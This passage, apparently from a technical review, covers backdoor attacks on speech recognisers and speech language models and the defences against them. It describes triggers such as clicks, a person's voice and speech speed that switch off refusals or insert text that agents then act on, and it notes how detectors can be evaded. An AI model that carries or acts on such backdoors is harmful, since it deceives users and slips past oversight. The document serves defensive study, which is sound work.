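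The triggers were a finger snap, a car horn, a hydraulic lift, and a forklift's reversing alarm with either two or three beeps. The target phrases were "reboot", "shut down", "turn left", "hey RV, stop" (RV is the robotic vehicle) and "move forward and stop". Bartolini and colleagues tried every sound with every phrase at poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5% (8 to 85 clips). They ran the training five times for each of the 100 combinations.

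The researchers poisoned a clip by joining the trigger sound to the beginning or end of the recording and adding the target phrase to the transcript, keeping the original speech and words. For example, a recording of "stop" followed by a car horn might have the transcript "stop shut down". Their description and diagram put the phrase on the same side as the sound, but their pseudocode puts it on the opposite side. If the description is right, the network could learn the horn much like an extra word with an unusual spelling. It would not have to transcribe the speech any differently, so the limited reach of a short sound would not matter. This may explain why a finger snap worked here while a single click failed for Fortier and colleagues, who wanted to replace the whole transcript.

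At a poisoning rate of 5%, all the triggers succeeded about 90% of the time when they came directly before or after speech. The length of the phrase made no clear difference, which fits the idea that the network easily produces the later words of a phrase it has learned. Results varied more without speech, and the hydraulic lift barely reached 60%. Bartolini and colleagues suspect that it sounded too similar to the industrial noise in the training set. That noise was paired with an empty transcript, so the network had also learned to write nothing when it heard it.

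Poisoning changed the word error rate on clean recordings by less than half a percentage point. But the test recordings came from the same seven speakers and the same list of 100 instructions as the training set, so this result does not show whether the model still transcribed other speech as well as before. All the tests used digital files. A filter that removes non-speech sounds weakened the attack.

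### Which part of a speech language model carries the backdoor

A speech language model takes audio as input through a speech encoder attached to a language model. A small network called a connector converts the encoder's output into the form in which the language model receives text. The language model then follows a written instruction, such as to transcribe the recording or name the speaker's emotion. Developers often take the encoder and the language model ready-made from different sources, so they may unknowingly use a poisoned part.

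Fortier and colleagues built such a system to find out which parts can carry a backdoor. Its encoder was WavLM Large, and they trained the last 15 of its 24 layers. The connector had three convolutional layers. The language model was TinyLlama. They left its 1.1 billion weights unchanged and trained a small set of added weights. The finished system transcribes speech and estimates the speaker's gender, age and emotion.

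They attacked one task at a time with the typewriter click, poisoning 5% of the clips for transcription and 7.5% for the other tasks. The target outputs were the transcript "This is a malicious sentence.", the emotion "angry", the gender "female" and the age 25. For transcription, they counted only an exact match with the target sentence as a success.

Training the whole system on poisoned data made the attack succeed 99.2% of the time on transcription and between 93.7% and 94.4% on the other three tasks. The poisoned system's word error rate on clean audiobook recordings was 2.1%, compared with 2.5% for an untampered system. With three other encoders, including Whisper's, the success rate on transcription was between 90.8% and 93.9%. The wav2vec 2.0 encoder was the most resistant overall, and with it the attack on age succeeded only 51.8% of the time.

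Fortier and colleagues then poisoned the parts separately. For the first seven rows of the table, they took the parts not trained on poisoned data from a clean system and kept them fixed. For the last three rows, they took one part from the fully poisoned system, kept it fixed, and trained the other two on clean data.

| Set-up | Success on transcription | Success on emotion |
|---|---|---|
| All parts trained on poisoned data | 99.2% | 93.7% |
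| Connector and language model poisoned | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Encoder and language model poisoned | 98.7% | 96.3% |
| Encoder and connector poisoned | 97.2% | 84.0% |
| Only the encoder poisoned | 95.9% | 90.1% |
| Only the connector poisoned | 59.0% | 85.3% |
| Only the language model poisoned | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| Poisoned encoder reused, the rest trained on clean data | 0.0% | 63.5% |
| Poisoned connector reused, the rest trained on clean data | 0.0% | 19.1% |
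| Poisoned language model reused, the rest trained on clean data | 0.0% | 17.2% |

Keeping one part clean did not protect the system, even when that part was the encoder. The connector and the language model together still reached 91.0% with a clean encoder, so some trace of the click must get through it. Only the encoder could carry both backdoors at almost full strength by itself, which makes sense because it determines what information about the sound reaches the later parts. The language model alone could not learn the transcription backdoor at all. Fortier and colleagues suggest that the connector can add information to the signal while converting it, whereas the language model mainly turns existing information into text.

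Small differences in the emotion column mean little. Accuracy on clean clips ranged from 46.4% to 70.6% across these set-ups, so the training was rather unstable. The 17.2% and 19.1% in the last two rows also include ordinary mistakes. The system chose among six emotions, and if its errors were spread evenly over the five wrong ones, it would mislabel about 6% to 9% of the clips as "angry".

The last three rows matter most to a developer who downloads a part from the internet. The transcription backdoor disappeared in all three cases, and only the emotion backdoor in the encoder kept much of its strength. Fortier and colleagues also reused poisoned encoders for gender and age, but both attacks failed.

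To find out where the backdoors were lost, they took 100 recordings per dataset and compared the internal numbers for each recording with and without the click. Their measure was cosine similarity. If *a* and *b* are the two lists of numbers, it is

cos(*a*, *b*) = *a* · *b* / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

A similarity of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. In an untampered system, the click made almost no difference. In the poisoned encoders, the similarity fell to 0.62 for transcription and 0.77–0.87 for the other tasks. After passing through a connector trained on clean data, the two versions were again almost identical for transcription, gender and age. For emotion, the similarity rose only to 0.93, so part of the click's effect reached the language model.

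Fortier and colleagues think this depends on how strongly the target output conflicts with the truth. A false transcript plainly contradicts the recording, as does the label "female" for a man's voice. Emotion is more ambiguous, since the same recording can sound fearful to one listener and angry to another, and the untampered system named the right emotion only 61.2% of the time. Clean training is therefore less likely to teach the new connector to remove a signal that points to "angry".

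The transcription result may have a simpler explanation, which is that the sentence "This is a malicious sentence." presumably never occurs in the clean training data, so a new connector and newly trained language model cannot learn to produce it from that data. This does not explain the result for gender, because the clean data contain many recordings labelled "female". Both explanations are conjectures.

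The result is reassuring only for attacks like the one Fortier and colleagues tested, which used a standard poisoning method and was not designed to make the backdoor survive further training. They also found that the poisoned clips were hard to separate from clean ones by clustering.

### A person's voice as the trigger

A speaker's voice is present throughout a sentence, so as a trigger it can affect more of the sentence than a click can. In earlier attacks that used voices as triggers, the attacker had to supply voice-converted recordings. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues planted a backdoor that responds to one person's ordinary speech. The attacker does nothing more after tampering with the model during fine-tuning, because the victim activates the backdoor by talking.

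Speech recognisers normally learn to give the same transcript no matter who says the words, and such an attack has to overcome this. Krčo and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model in two phases. In the first, it learned to identify 251 speakers while continuing to transcribe their speech. In the second, it learned to write "I am hacked" when the target person spoke and correct transcripts for everybody else.

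They chose the actor Judi Dench as their main target because a public collection of celebrity recordings contains a lot of her speech. They trained on only two minutes of it, plus 18 minutes generated by voice-cloning software. On the medium-sized version of Whisper, the attack succeeded 72.6% of the time with the real speech alone and 90.2% with the cloned speech added. All the test clips were real and came from other recording sessions, so the network could not rely on the sound of a particular studio or microphone.

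The table shows results for two speech recognisers and two speech language models, averaged over three training runs. The researchers used part of LibriSpeech in training, but none of FLEURS or VoxPopuli, two other collections of speech. The last three columns give the word error rate before and after the attack.

| Model | Attack success rate | False activations, other celebrities | LibriSpeech | FLEURS | VoxPopuli |
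|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90.2% | 1.7% | 3.46% → 4.15% | 6.69% → 13.24% | 12.48% → 16.21% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% → 3.05% | 9.2% → 10.29% | 13.1% → 14.67% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 3.8% | 3.54% → 3.88% | 5.87% → 30.92% | 13.84% → 14.61% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4% | 3.8% | 5.75% → 1.87% | 9.90% → 26.32% | 12.88% → 10.44% |

Whisper-medium's average success rate comes from three uneven runs. The standard deviation was 14.3 percentage points, and since no rate can exceed 100%, one run must have had a success rate of about 74% and the other two more than 96%. The average false activation rate of 1.7% corresponds to four of 80 clips in one run and none in the others.

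Parakeet kept most of its accuracy. Whisper-medium made nearly twice as many errors on FLEURS as before, which a developer who compared it with the public version would notice. None of these errors were false triggers of the backdoor, because the model never wrote "I am hacked" on that collection. Since the comparison is with the original models, it does not show how much of the lost accuracy came from the backdoor and how much from further training on a narrow set of recordings. The Qwen models did much worse, writing "I am hacked" for 26.1% (3B) and 19.5% (7B) of the FLEURS recordings. None of those recordings were by Dench, so anyone who used the models widely would soon discover the attack.

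Dench's voice was also a favourable case. For four other actors, the average success rate on Whisper-medium was between 49.9% and 67.7%. The rate varied widely by model, and across the same four voices it averaged 25.9% on the small version of Whisper, 86.8% on the large one and 61.9% on Parakeet. On the four speech language models in this comparison, it averaged between 18.0% and 32.0%. On Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, it was only 20.5%, compared with 92.4% for Dench. The headline figures therefore show what is possible with a well-chosen target, and an attacker who wants a particular person may have much less success.

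People whose voices resemble the target's can also activate the backdoor. Krčo and colleagues tested Whisper-medium on the 16 speakers whose voices speaker recognition software rated closest to each target's. When the target was Naomi Watts, 10.9% of these speakers' clips activated the backdoor, and those clips came from ten of the 16 people. For Dench, the rate was 2.8%. It rose to 7.2% on the large version of Whisper, which also responded more reliably to Dench herself. Measured similarity did not fully predict whose voices would activate the backdoor. In one test with speakers who shared Dench's accent, all 22 false activations came from two people.

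Background noise and echoes weakened the attack only moderately. The success rate for Dench on Whisper-medium fell from 90.2% to 81.4% with background noise 10 decibels quieter than the speech, and to 83.5% with simulated echoes. When the researchers limited the recordings to the frequencies of a telephone line, 300 to 3,400 Hz, the success rate averaged 53.2% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 49 points. For the results to vary that much, the attack must have almost never worked in one run and nearly always worked in another. The models trained in these runs probably learned to recognise Dench by different features of her voice, some of which a telephone line removes.

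Skipping the first phase of training, while keeping the total amount of training the same, made little difference to how often Whisper-medium output "I am hacked" for Dench. But the model also output the phrase for 2.5% of other speakers' clips, compared with none in the corresponding runs with both phases, and its word error rate on LibriSpeech was 5.43% instead of 4.15%.

The encoder held information about the speaker after either kind of training. A simple linear classifier could pick out Dench's clips from the internal numbers of both models with about 98% accuracy. After two-phase training, however, the difference between Dench and other people accounted for 72% of the variation along the main direction in these numbers, compared with less than 1% after one-phase training. Krčo and colleagues then took 16 clips on which only the two-phase model wrote the target phrase. When they copied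 the output of one late encoder layer from that model into the one-phase model, the one-phase model wrote the phrase for 12 of the clips. This is direct evidence that the encoder carried the backdoor, and it agrees with what Fortier and colleagues had found with the typewriter click.

A fixed phrase is the easiest output to teach. Krčo and colleagues also trained Whisper-medium to reverse the meaning of what Dench said by adding or removing a "not". The rest of the transcript would remain correct, so a reader would have little reason to doubt it. The attack worked in 35.0% of the clips where such a change was possible, while an untampered Whisper made the same change by mistake in 3.4%. Reversing the meaning is harder to teach than a fixed phrase because the network has to find the right place in each new sentence, and it has little to learn from when only one or two words of each training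 example differ from the truth. Without the first phase, the success rate was only 12.6%. The attack also raised the word error rate on FLEURS from 6.7% to 19.7%.

Software agents that read a transcript could also act on instructions the backdoor had inserted into it. They did so in up to 94.8% of cases according to the paper's results table, which counts only transcripts where the insertion succeeded, and 87.5% according to its abstract. Further fine-tuning on clean recordings removed the backdoor almost completely from Whisper but often left part of it in a Qwen model.

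### Triggers that switch off refusals

A speech language model can also respond to requests, and its developers train it to refuse harmful ones. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in the Noise*, planted backdoors that make a model answer such requests when the recording has a certain acoustic feature. The target output is therefore a kind of behaviour with no fixed wording. This is probably easier to teach than a false transcript, even though the answers may be long, because the trigger only has to switch the model from refusing to answering, and the model can already write the answers.

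Lin and colleagues tested changes in speed, emotion, accent and volume, as well as added background noise, as triggers. They fine-tuned MiniCPM-o, Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni on their own collection of harmful requests, with the trigger in 5% of the training examples. They also mixed in 1,000 harmless conversations to preserve normal behaviour. They tested the models on this collection and on others, including AdvBench, an older set of harmful requests.

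Their attack success rate is the share of triggered requests that the model answered, and their clean accuracy is the share of untriggered requests that it refused. Subtracting the clean accuracy from 100% gives the share of untriggered requests that the model answered. The table compares this share with the attack success rate, both averaged over the three models.

| Trigger | Own collection, with trigger | Own collection, without | AdvBench, with trigger | AdvBench, without |
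|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 100% | 0% | 99.4% | 2.0% |
| Emotion | 100% | 0.7% | 98.0% | 1.6% |
| Noise | 88.7% | 0.7% | 99.0% | 0.6% |
| Accent | 51.1% | 1.1% | 53.0% | 45.3% |
| Volume | 4.9% | 10.4% | 6.7% | 29.7% |

Speed, emotion and noise were very effective triggers, and they also worked on requests from a different source. Accent was a weaker trigger than its success rates suggest. On AdvBench, the models answered 53.0% of the requests with the chosen accent but also 45.3% without it, so most of the apparent success there came from general damage to the models' ability to refuse. On the researchers' own collection, the accent made a clear difference, though it ranged from 34.3% on Qwen2-Audio to 78.2% on MiniCPM-o.

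Volume did not work at all as a trigger, and the models answered fewer requests with it than without it. Lin and colleagues conclude that current encoders are not very sensitive to loudness. A likely reason is that people speak at different distances from their microphones, so ordinary training data contains the same words at many volumes and the encoder learns to ignore the difference.

The number of poisoned examples mattered less for the strong triggers. Emotion exceeded 90% on all three models at a poisoning rate of 3%. The overall training error was nearly the same throughout training with and without the poisoned examples, so a developer who watched only that error would have seen nothing unusual.

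These backdoors may benefit the person speaking to the model, rather than an attacker who wants to control somebody else's device. The speaker can talk faster or play a noise to activate the backdoor without having to hide it from anyone nearby. Someone who habitually speaks quickly could activate the same backdoor for months without noticing, because it visibly affects only requests that the model would normally refuse.

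## Detecting poisoned data, triggered recordings and tampered models

A backdoored model does well in ordinary accuracy tests, so defenders need other ways to find the backdoor. Which methods they can use depends on what they have access to. A developer who trains a model can search the training set for poisoned examples. A company that uses somebody else's model usually doesn't have the training set, but it can test the model before installing it and then check every incoming recording for triggers.

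### Poisoned training sets

A backdoored network can label one clip "left" because it contains the sound of that word, and label a poisoned clip of "stop" as "left" because it contains the trigger. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) uses this difference to find poisoned examples. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, runs every training example through it, and records the activations, or output values, of the units in the last layer before the output.

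Software then takes each label separately, condenses the activations to ten numbers per example, and sorts the examples into two clusters with k-means. K-means starts with two centre points, assigns every example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing.

K-means always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. One clue is their size. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 30% to 70%, while a class with 15% poisoned examples split 15% to 85%. Another clue is the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are. If *a* is an example's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and *b* its average distance to the other cluster, its score is

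(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

Clean classes never averaged more than 0.11, but two of the ten poisoned classes didn't either. The most reliable check was to train a new network without the suspect cluster, then use it to label the examples in that cluster. For handwritten zeros, the new network gave 96% of the clean examples the label they had in the training data, but did so for only 1% of the poisoned examples. It put 90% of the poisoned examples in the class they had come from.

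Chen and colleagues separated poisoned from clean examples almost perfectly in handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. They did not test speech, and they poisoned between about 10% and 33% of the target class. In the keyword experiment with the 21,000 Hz tone, only about 6% of the target class was poisoned. K-means tends to produce clusters of similar extent, so it may not place such a small group in its own cluster.

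Activation clustering also assumes that poisoned examples differ more from clean ones than clean ones differ from each other. This is reasonable for a network with a single task, since a network trained to read digits doesn't need to distinguish different ways of writing a zero. Chen and colleagues tested the assumption by merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, and the method still found the poisoned examples. The network had not been trained to tell a 7 from an 8, so the two did not form strong groups.

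A speech language model does have to learn such differences. Fortier and colleagues used a typewriter click to poison a model that uses the output of one encoder for four tasks, which are transcription and recognising age, emotion and gender. They applied activation clustering to that output, but splitting it into two clusters did not isolate the poisoned recordings for any task. For transcription, age and emotion, the clusters mostly separated men from women. In the attack on age, one cluster was 98% male, and only 35% of its recordings were poisoned. A split by gender would have exposed the attack on gender, in which recordings of men were labelled "female", but the clusters for that attack did not follow gender.

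With four clusters, the poisoned recordings ended up together in every case. Fortier and colleagues found that number by trial and error, which they could do because they knew which recordings they had poisoned. A defender would not know how many clusters to use or which one to remove. In the emotion test, 84% of the recordings in one cluster were of the sentence "It's eleven o'clock", so a cluster can stand out for reasons unrelated to an attack. Cluster sizes and silhouette scores also become less reliable as the number of clusters grows.

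Some of the failure may come from how Fortier and colleagues ran the test. They condensed the data with principal component analysis, which Chen and colleagues had found less effective than the method they chose, independent component analysis. They also used the encoder's output instead of the last hidden layer. But an encoder trained to recognise gender will represent gender strongly whichever method the defender uses.

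### Mixing a recording with other speech

A defender without the training set can still send altered copies of a recording to the model and compare the outputs. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) did this with images in *STRIP*. When they blended a picture of an 8 with pictures of other digits, the network's prediction varied from blend to blend, but when the 8 carried the trigger, the prediction was always 7, the attacker's target. A trigger that works with any input is useful to an attacker, but it also makes the output unusually hard to change, which a defender can treat as a sign of a backdoor.

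For speech, the defender mixes the recording with *N* clean clips and measures how uncertain the network is about the mixtures:

*H* = (1/*N*) Σ_n (−Σ_i *p*_(n,i) log₂ *p*_(n,i))

Here *p*_(n,i) is the probability that the network gives to word *i* for mixture *n*. If the network splits the probability equally between "stop" and "yes", the mixture adds 1 to the sum over *n*. If it gives "left" 98% and one other word 2%, the mixture adds 0.14. A low *H* suggests a trigger, but *H* would also be low if the network gave a different, confident answer to each mixture, even though changing answers point to a clean clip.

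The defender sets the threshold using only clean clips. For a false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is the value below which 1% of the clean clips fall. In *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019) tested this on spoken digits from Speech Commands, with random noise as the trigger and 100 mixtures per clip. At a 1% false alarm rate, the method missed 5.4% of the triggered clips with one convolutional network and 7.8% with another. At 0.5%, it missed 8.1% and 9.3%. These figures exclude triggered clips that failed to activate the backdoor.

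Xin and Lv (2026), in *SpeechGuard*, adapted the method to differences in loudness. Their paper appeared online in 2026, but they presented the work at a conference in 2024. If the added clip is much louder than the recording under test, it may drown out the trigger, and if it is much quieter, it may not disturb even clean speech. They therefore scale the added clip *p* before mixing it with the recording *x*:

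*x* + α*p*,  α = √(Σ*x*² / (10^(q/10) Σ*p*²))

With their setting of *q* = 10 decibels, the recording always has ten times the power of the added clip. They do not compare this with the original method on the same recordings, so it is unclear how much the scaling helps.

Xin and Lv poisoned 1% of the training clips, using random noise, an environmental sound or a 6,000 Hz tone as the trigger, none of which changes the speech itself. On ten keywords, at a 1% false alarm rate, their detection method missed at most 1.5% of triggered clips with a convolutional network. With an LSTM, it missed 2.9% of clips with noise, 10.0% with the tone and 16.1% with the environmental sound. People can easily hear the tone, although Xin and Lv call it ultrasonic and inaudible.

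### Adding a test for fragile triggers

Mixing a recording with other speech may disable the trigger, because the added speech has its own pitch, emotion and echoes, which can hide the feature that the backdoor responds to. *STEP*, published by Wang and colleagues in March 2026, therefore also checks for fragile triggers. For example, room echoes may stop working as a trigger after a slight distortion that leaves the words and the voice recognisable, and the model then returns to the correct label. A recording is suspicious if its label is too stable when mixed with other speech, or too unstable under mild distortion.

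The software first records the label that the model gives to the recording *x*. It then mixes *x* with randomly chosen clean recordings:

α*x* + (1 − α)*x*_rand

It does this with three values of α and five random recordings for each, and calculates the share of the five labels that differ from the original one. A clean recording might give 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 as the added speech gets louder, while a triggered one might give 0, 0 and 0.

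Next, the software makes 11 mildly distorted copies of the recording, for example by adding noise, simulating a room, removing high frequencies or changing the speed. It assigns each copy a 1 if the label changes and a 0 if it stays the same.

A separate detector evaluates each set of numbers. Both are one-class support vector machines, which learn from clean recordings what normal results look like and score new recordings by how far they depart from them. The defender needs no examples of triggered speech. The software rescales the mixing score *s*_B and the distortion score *s*_P to run from 0 to 1 and combines them:

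*s* = (1 − β)*s*_P + β*s*_B,  β = (1/σ_B²) / (1/σ_P² + 1/σ_B²)

σ² is the variance of each score on clean recordings, so the steadier score counts for more. If the variance is 0.01 for mixing and 0.03 for distortion, β is 0.75. The whole procedure takes 26 extra queries per recording. It uses only the model's labels, whereas *STRIP* needs the probabilities, which many commercial services keep to themselves.

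Wang and colleagues reproduced seven attacks on a network that identifies 251 speakers from audiobook recordings. Their main measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered recording gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect detection 100%. They also report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the share of triggered recordings the detector misses equals the share of clean recordings it wrongly flags.

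| Trigger | AUROC, *STRIP* | AUROC, *STEP* | Equal error rate, *STEP* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tone | 99.97% | 99.97% | 0.51% |
| "Ultrasonic" tone | 99.97% | 100.00% | 0.06% |
| Everyday sound | 100.00% | 99.85% | 0.31% |
| Pitch (PBSM) | 91.61% | 97.34% | 8.47% |
| Musical effects (JingleBack) | 88.42% | 94.96% | 8.13% |
| Emotion (EmoBack) | 76.56% | 97.65% | 6.78% |
| Room echoes (TrojanRoom) | 76.23% | 95.67% | 7.53% |
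| Average | 90.39% | 97.92% | 4.54% |

*STEP* and *STRIP* both detect added sounds almost perfectly. *STEP* does better only on the four triggers that change the speech, where its AUROC averages 96.4%, compared with 83.2% for *STRIP*. Most of this advantage comes from distortion, which on its own reached 94.4% for emotion and 94.0% for room echoes, while mixing alone reached 56.6% and 58.1%. Mixing did better on the fixed tone, with 99.8% compared with 89.5% for distortion.

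Results for keyword spotting varied more. On the twelve-answer Speech Commands test, the AUROC was 97.5% with the same network design, 92.6% with a convolutional network, the most common design for keyword spotters, and 91.5% with a recurrent one. The equal error rates for the convolutional and recurrent networks were 10.6% and 11.7%, so a threshold that caught about 89% of triggered clips would also flag about 11% of clean ones. The change of design must account for most of the drop, because changing the task alone had barely reduced detection performance. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to changing both together.

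### Why methods for images failed

Wang and colleagues also tried three detectors developed for images. One of them, SCALE-UP, increases an image's pixel values and checks whether the model's answer stays the same. The equivalent for sound is turning up the volume, but speech software usually adjusts every recording to a standard level first, which cancels the change. SCALE-UP's average AUROC was 50.01%, but it exceeded 98% in a separate test on speaker verification software without this adjustment.

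NEO covers small parts of a picture to see whether the model's answer changes. Wang and colleagues adapted it to audio by replacing random 100-millisecond stretches with noise, but its average AUROC was 49.56%, no better than guessing. They explain that room echoes, emotion and musical effects run through the entire recording, so covering a short stretch does not remove them. That does not explain why NEO also failed on the fixed tone and the everyday sound, which they describe as localised. Perhaps these triggers lasted much longer than 100 milliseconds.

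TeCo compares the model's answers under many kinds of distortion. Its average AUROC was 22.8%, and for room echoes it was 4.8%. Scores this far below 50% mean that TeCo usually rated clean recordings as more suspicious than triggered ones. Wang and colleagues think that the distortions damaged clean speech more than the triggers. But they also say that TeCo flags recordings whose answers stay stable, so that damage should have helped it detect the triggered ones. A likelier explanation is that distortion destroyed the triggers, as in *STEP*. Reversing the scores would not be a safe fix, because TeCo usually ranked recordings correctly for the "ultrasonic" tone, with an AUROC of 85.4%.

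### How far the results for *STEP* carry

All seven attacks used a poisoning rate of 20%, although many attacks on speech work with 1% or less. Heavy poisoning may make a backdoor easier to detect, since Gao and colleagues found that their method works better when the trigger succeeds more reliably. Xin and Lv used a poisoning rate of 1% in the LSTM tests where they report high miss rates. Their network and task were also different, so the lower poisoning rate may not explain the misses, but the near-perfect results for added sounds in the table could well be optimistic.

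The "ultrasonic" tone cannot have been ultrasonic when it reached the network, because both datasets have 16,000 samples a second. At this rate, a computed 21,000 Hz tone has exactly the same samples as a 5,000 Hz tone. The trigger may have been generated this way, in which case two of the seven triggers were ordinary audible tones.

In the physical test by Wang and colleagues, *STEP* caught all of the roughly 175 recordings that still activated a backdoor. These came from at most 60 different clips, and the researchers did not report a false alarm rate for clean clips recorded in the same way. Playing and re-recording a clip distorts it, so *STEP* might have flagged some clean ones too.

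Wang and colleagues did not test *STEP* against an attacker who knows how it works. They argue that such an attacker faces a dilemma, because a trigger strong enough to survive distortion will probably also dominate a mixture, but they leave the question open. They also have not applied the method to speech recognisers. A transcript can change slightly without being wrong, so the detector would have to measure how similar two transcripts are instead of just checking whether a label has changed.

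### Tampered models

A defender who has neither the training set nor a triggered recording can still test a model for a backdoor before installing it. In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) train a neural network to recognise other networks that contain a backdoor, also called a Trojan. Their method requires only a small set of clean data and the suspect model's output probabilities.

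They first train 2,048 clean networks and 2,048 backdoored ones for the same task as the suspect model. These are called shadow models. For the backdoored ones, software picks a random trigger *t* and inserts it into some of the training clips:

*x*′ = (1 − *m*)*x* + *m*((1 − α)*t* + α*x*)

For sound, *m* is 1 while the trigger plays and 0 elsewhere, and α sets how much of the original sound remains audible under the trigger. The target output and the poisoning rate, from 5% to 50%, are also chosen at random.

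Every shadow model then receives the same ten inputs. With ten keywords, each input produces ten probabilities, so 100 numbers describe a model. A small network, the meta-classifier, learns to tell from these numbers whether the model has a backdoor. The ten inputs start as random noise, and training adjusts them together with the meta-classifier's weights:

minimise over *X* and θ:  Σ_i *L*(META(*R*_i(*X*); θ), *b*_i)

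*X* stands for the inputs, θ for the weights, *R*_i(*X*) for the outputs of shadow model *i*, and *b*_i for whether that model has a backdoor. *L* is the cross-entropy error. Training thus finds the sounds for which the outputs of clean and backdoored models differ most. To check a new model, the defender feeds it these ten sounds and passes its outputs to the meta-classifier.

Xu and colleagues compared several methods for detecting tampered models on keyword spotters trained on ten Speech Commands words. AUROC here is the probability that a tampered model gets a higher score than a clean one.

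| Method | Trigger of 0.05 to 0.2 seconds | Trigger mixed into the whole clip |
|---|---|---|
| Meta neural analysis | 99.90% | 99.83% |
| The same with clean shadow models only | 87.45% | 85.91% |
| Neural Cleanse | 91.21% | 96.68% |
| *STRIP*, adapted | 89.84% | 85.94% |
| Activation clustering | 79.69% | 82.86% |

For each label, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that makes the network give that label to every input. If one label needs a much smaller change than the others, that label may be a backdoor's target. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is unfair to *STRIP*, which is meant to judge single inputs rather than whole models.

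The shadow models do not have to be very accurate. Xu and colleagues trained theirs on a dataset 25 times smaller, so they reached only 66.0% accuracy, compared with 83.4% for the models under test. But the number of shadow models needed is a serious obstacle. Preparing the test for a small network that reads digits took about 14 hours on one graphics card, although each check afterwards took less than 3 milliseconds. This is practical for keyword spotters, but training thousands of versions of a recogniser like Whisper is not feasible.

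The scores above 99% also depend on the defender guessing the kind of trigger correctly. In the speech test, the attacker's and defender's triggers were random signals of nearly the same type. Xu and colleagues got good results on unfamiliar triggers and attack methods, but only with images. Nobody has shown that a meta-classifier trained with random-noise triggers would detect a backdoor that responds to an angry voice or a room's echoes.

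An attacker who knows the meta-classifier can also train a backdoored model that it will classify as clean. Xu and colleagues found that this always defeated their basic method. When they gave the meta-classifier new random weights, which the attacker could not know, its AUROC against this attack was 88.9% for short triggers and 90.5% for mixed ones. *Game of Trojans* (2024) describes a later attack that brought the method's AUROC on Speech Commands close to zero but somewhat reduced the backdoored model's accuracy.

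The largest effort since then was TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA that began in 2020. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) compare two main approaches to detection. Weight analysis looks for statistical irregularities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has other models for comparison, but becomes much less effective as models grow. Trigger inversion, the approach behind Neural Cleanse, reconstructs a possible trigger. It was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's tests, especially on larger models, but needs far more computation.

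TrojAI's test models worked with images, text, reinforcement learning and cybersecurity data, but not speech. Reese and colleagues found that detectors for one kind of data often failed on another, and that adapting them took a lot of work. The programme's results therefore may not hold for keyword spotters, even though these models are small enough for weight analysis. The programme also found "natural Trojans", shortcuts that untampered models had learned by accident and an attacker could exploit.

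A more recent method checks models that developers have adapted by training a small set of added weights, as Fortier and colleagues did with their language model. Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, classify such models using summary measures of the weights in each layer. Their method did better than other weight-based detectors on attacks and datasets it had not been trained on. But they also found that a detector can do very well on familiar attacks and much less well on new ones. For the same reason, it is unclear whether the speech results of Xu and colleagues would hold for new attacks.

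### False alarms when triggers are rare

A detector that checks every recording has to cope with the fact that nearly all recordings are clean. Let *r* be the share of recordings that contain a trigger, *d* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* its false alarm rate. The probability that an alarm is genuine is

*dr* / (*dr* + *f*(1 − *r*))

The share of recordings that are triggered is unknown and would vary from one system to another. Suppose it is one in 100,000. Ten million recordings would then include 100 triggered ones and 9,999,900 clean ones. A detector with a false alarm rate of 1% would raise 99,999 false alarms on the clean recordings. Even if it caught all 100 triggered recordings, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be genuine.

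Published detectors often have higher false alarm rates than that. If *STEP* ran at its equal error rate on the convolutional keyword spotter, one alarm in about 11,900 would be genuine. *MDTD* (2023), which presents another detector for triggered inputs, allowed a false alarm rate of 15% in its keyword test. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.001%. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's rate is this low, a tester would need to run it on about 300,000 clean clips without a false alarm, nearly three times as many clips as Speech Commands contains.

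Looking at all the alarms together would not help much. If the false alarms were spread evenly over ten words, about 10,000 of them would be for "left". That number would typically vary by about 95 in either direction by chance, so a hundred genuine alarms would hardly stand out.

How much false alarms matter depends on how flagged recordings are handled. Nobody could investigate 100,000 recordings by ear, but a smart speaker could ask its owner to confirm a flagged command. At a 1% false-alarm rate, that means one needless question per hundred commands. A company could also limit the check to commands that unlock a door or spend money.

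Tests of whole models raise fewer false alarms, because a company installs few models and checks each one only once. Still, if one model in 1,000 were tampered with, and a test caught 99% of tampered models with a 1% false alarm rate, only about one in 11 flagged models would have been tampered with. The company would reject the other ten or spend time trying to repair them, though they were sound.

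## Blocking triggers and removing backdoors

A company that wants to keep using a suspect model can clean every recording before the model receives it, to try to remove any trigger, but this leaves the backdoor in place. The company can also change the model's weights to try to remove the backdoor itself. Both methods can make the model worse at recognising ordinary speech.

### Filters against ultrasound

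A low-pass filter removes all frequencies above a chosen limit. With a limit of 8,000 Hz, it would remove the 21,000 Hz tone from the keyword experiment and leave the words unchanged. Bartolini and colleagues cite earlier work in which low-pass filters made ultrasonic triggers harmless.

Converting the audio to 16,000 samples a second does the same, but only if the software filters the sound first. Otherwise, the tone becomes one of 5,000 Hz. Neither method stops ultrasound that the microphone has already turned into an audible tone.

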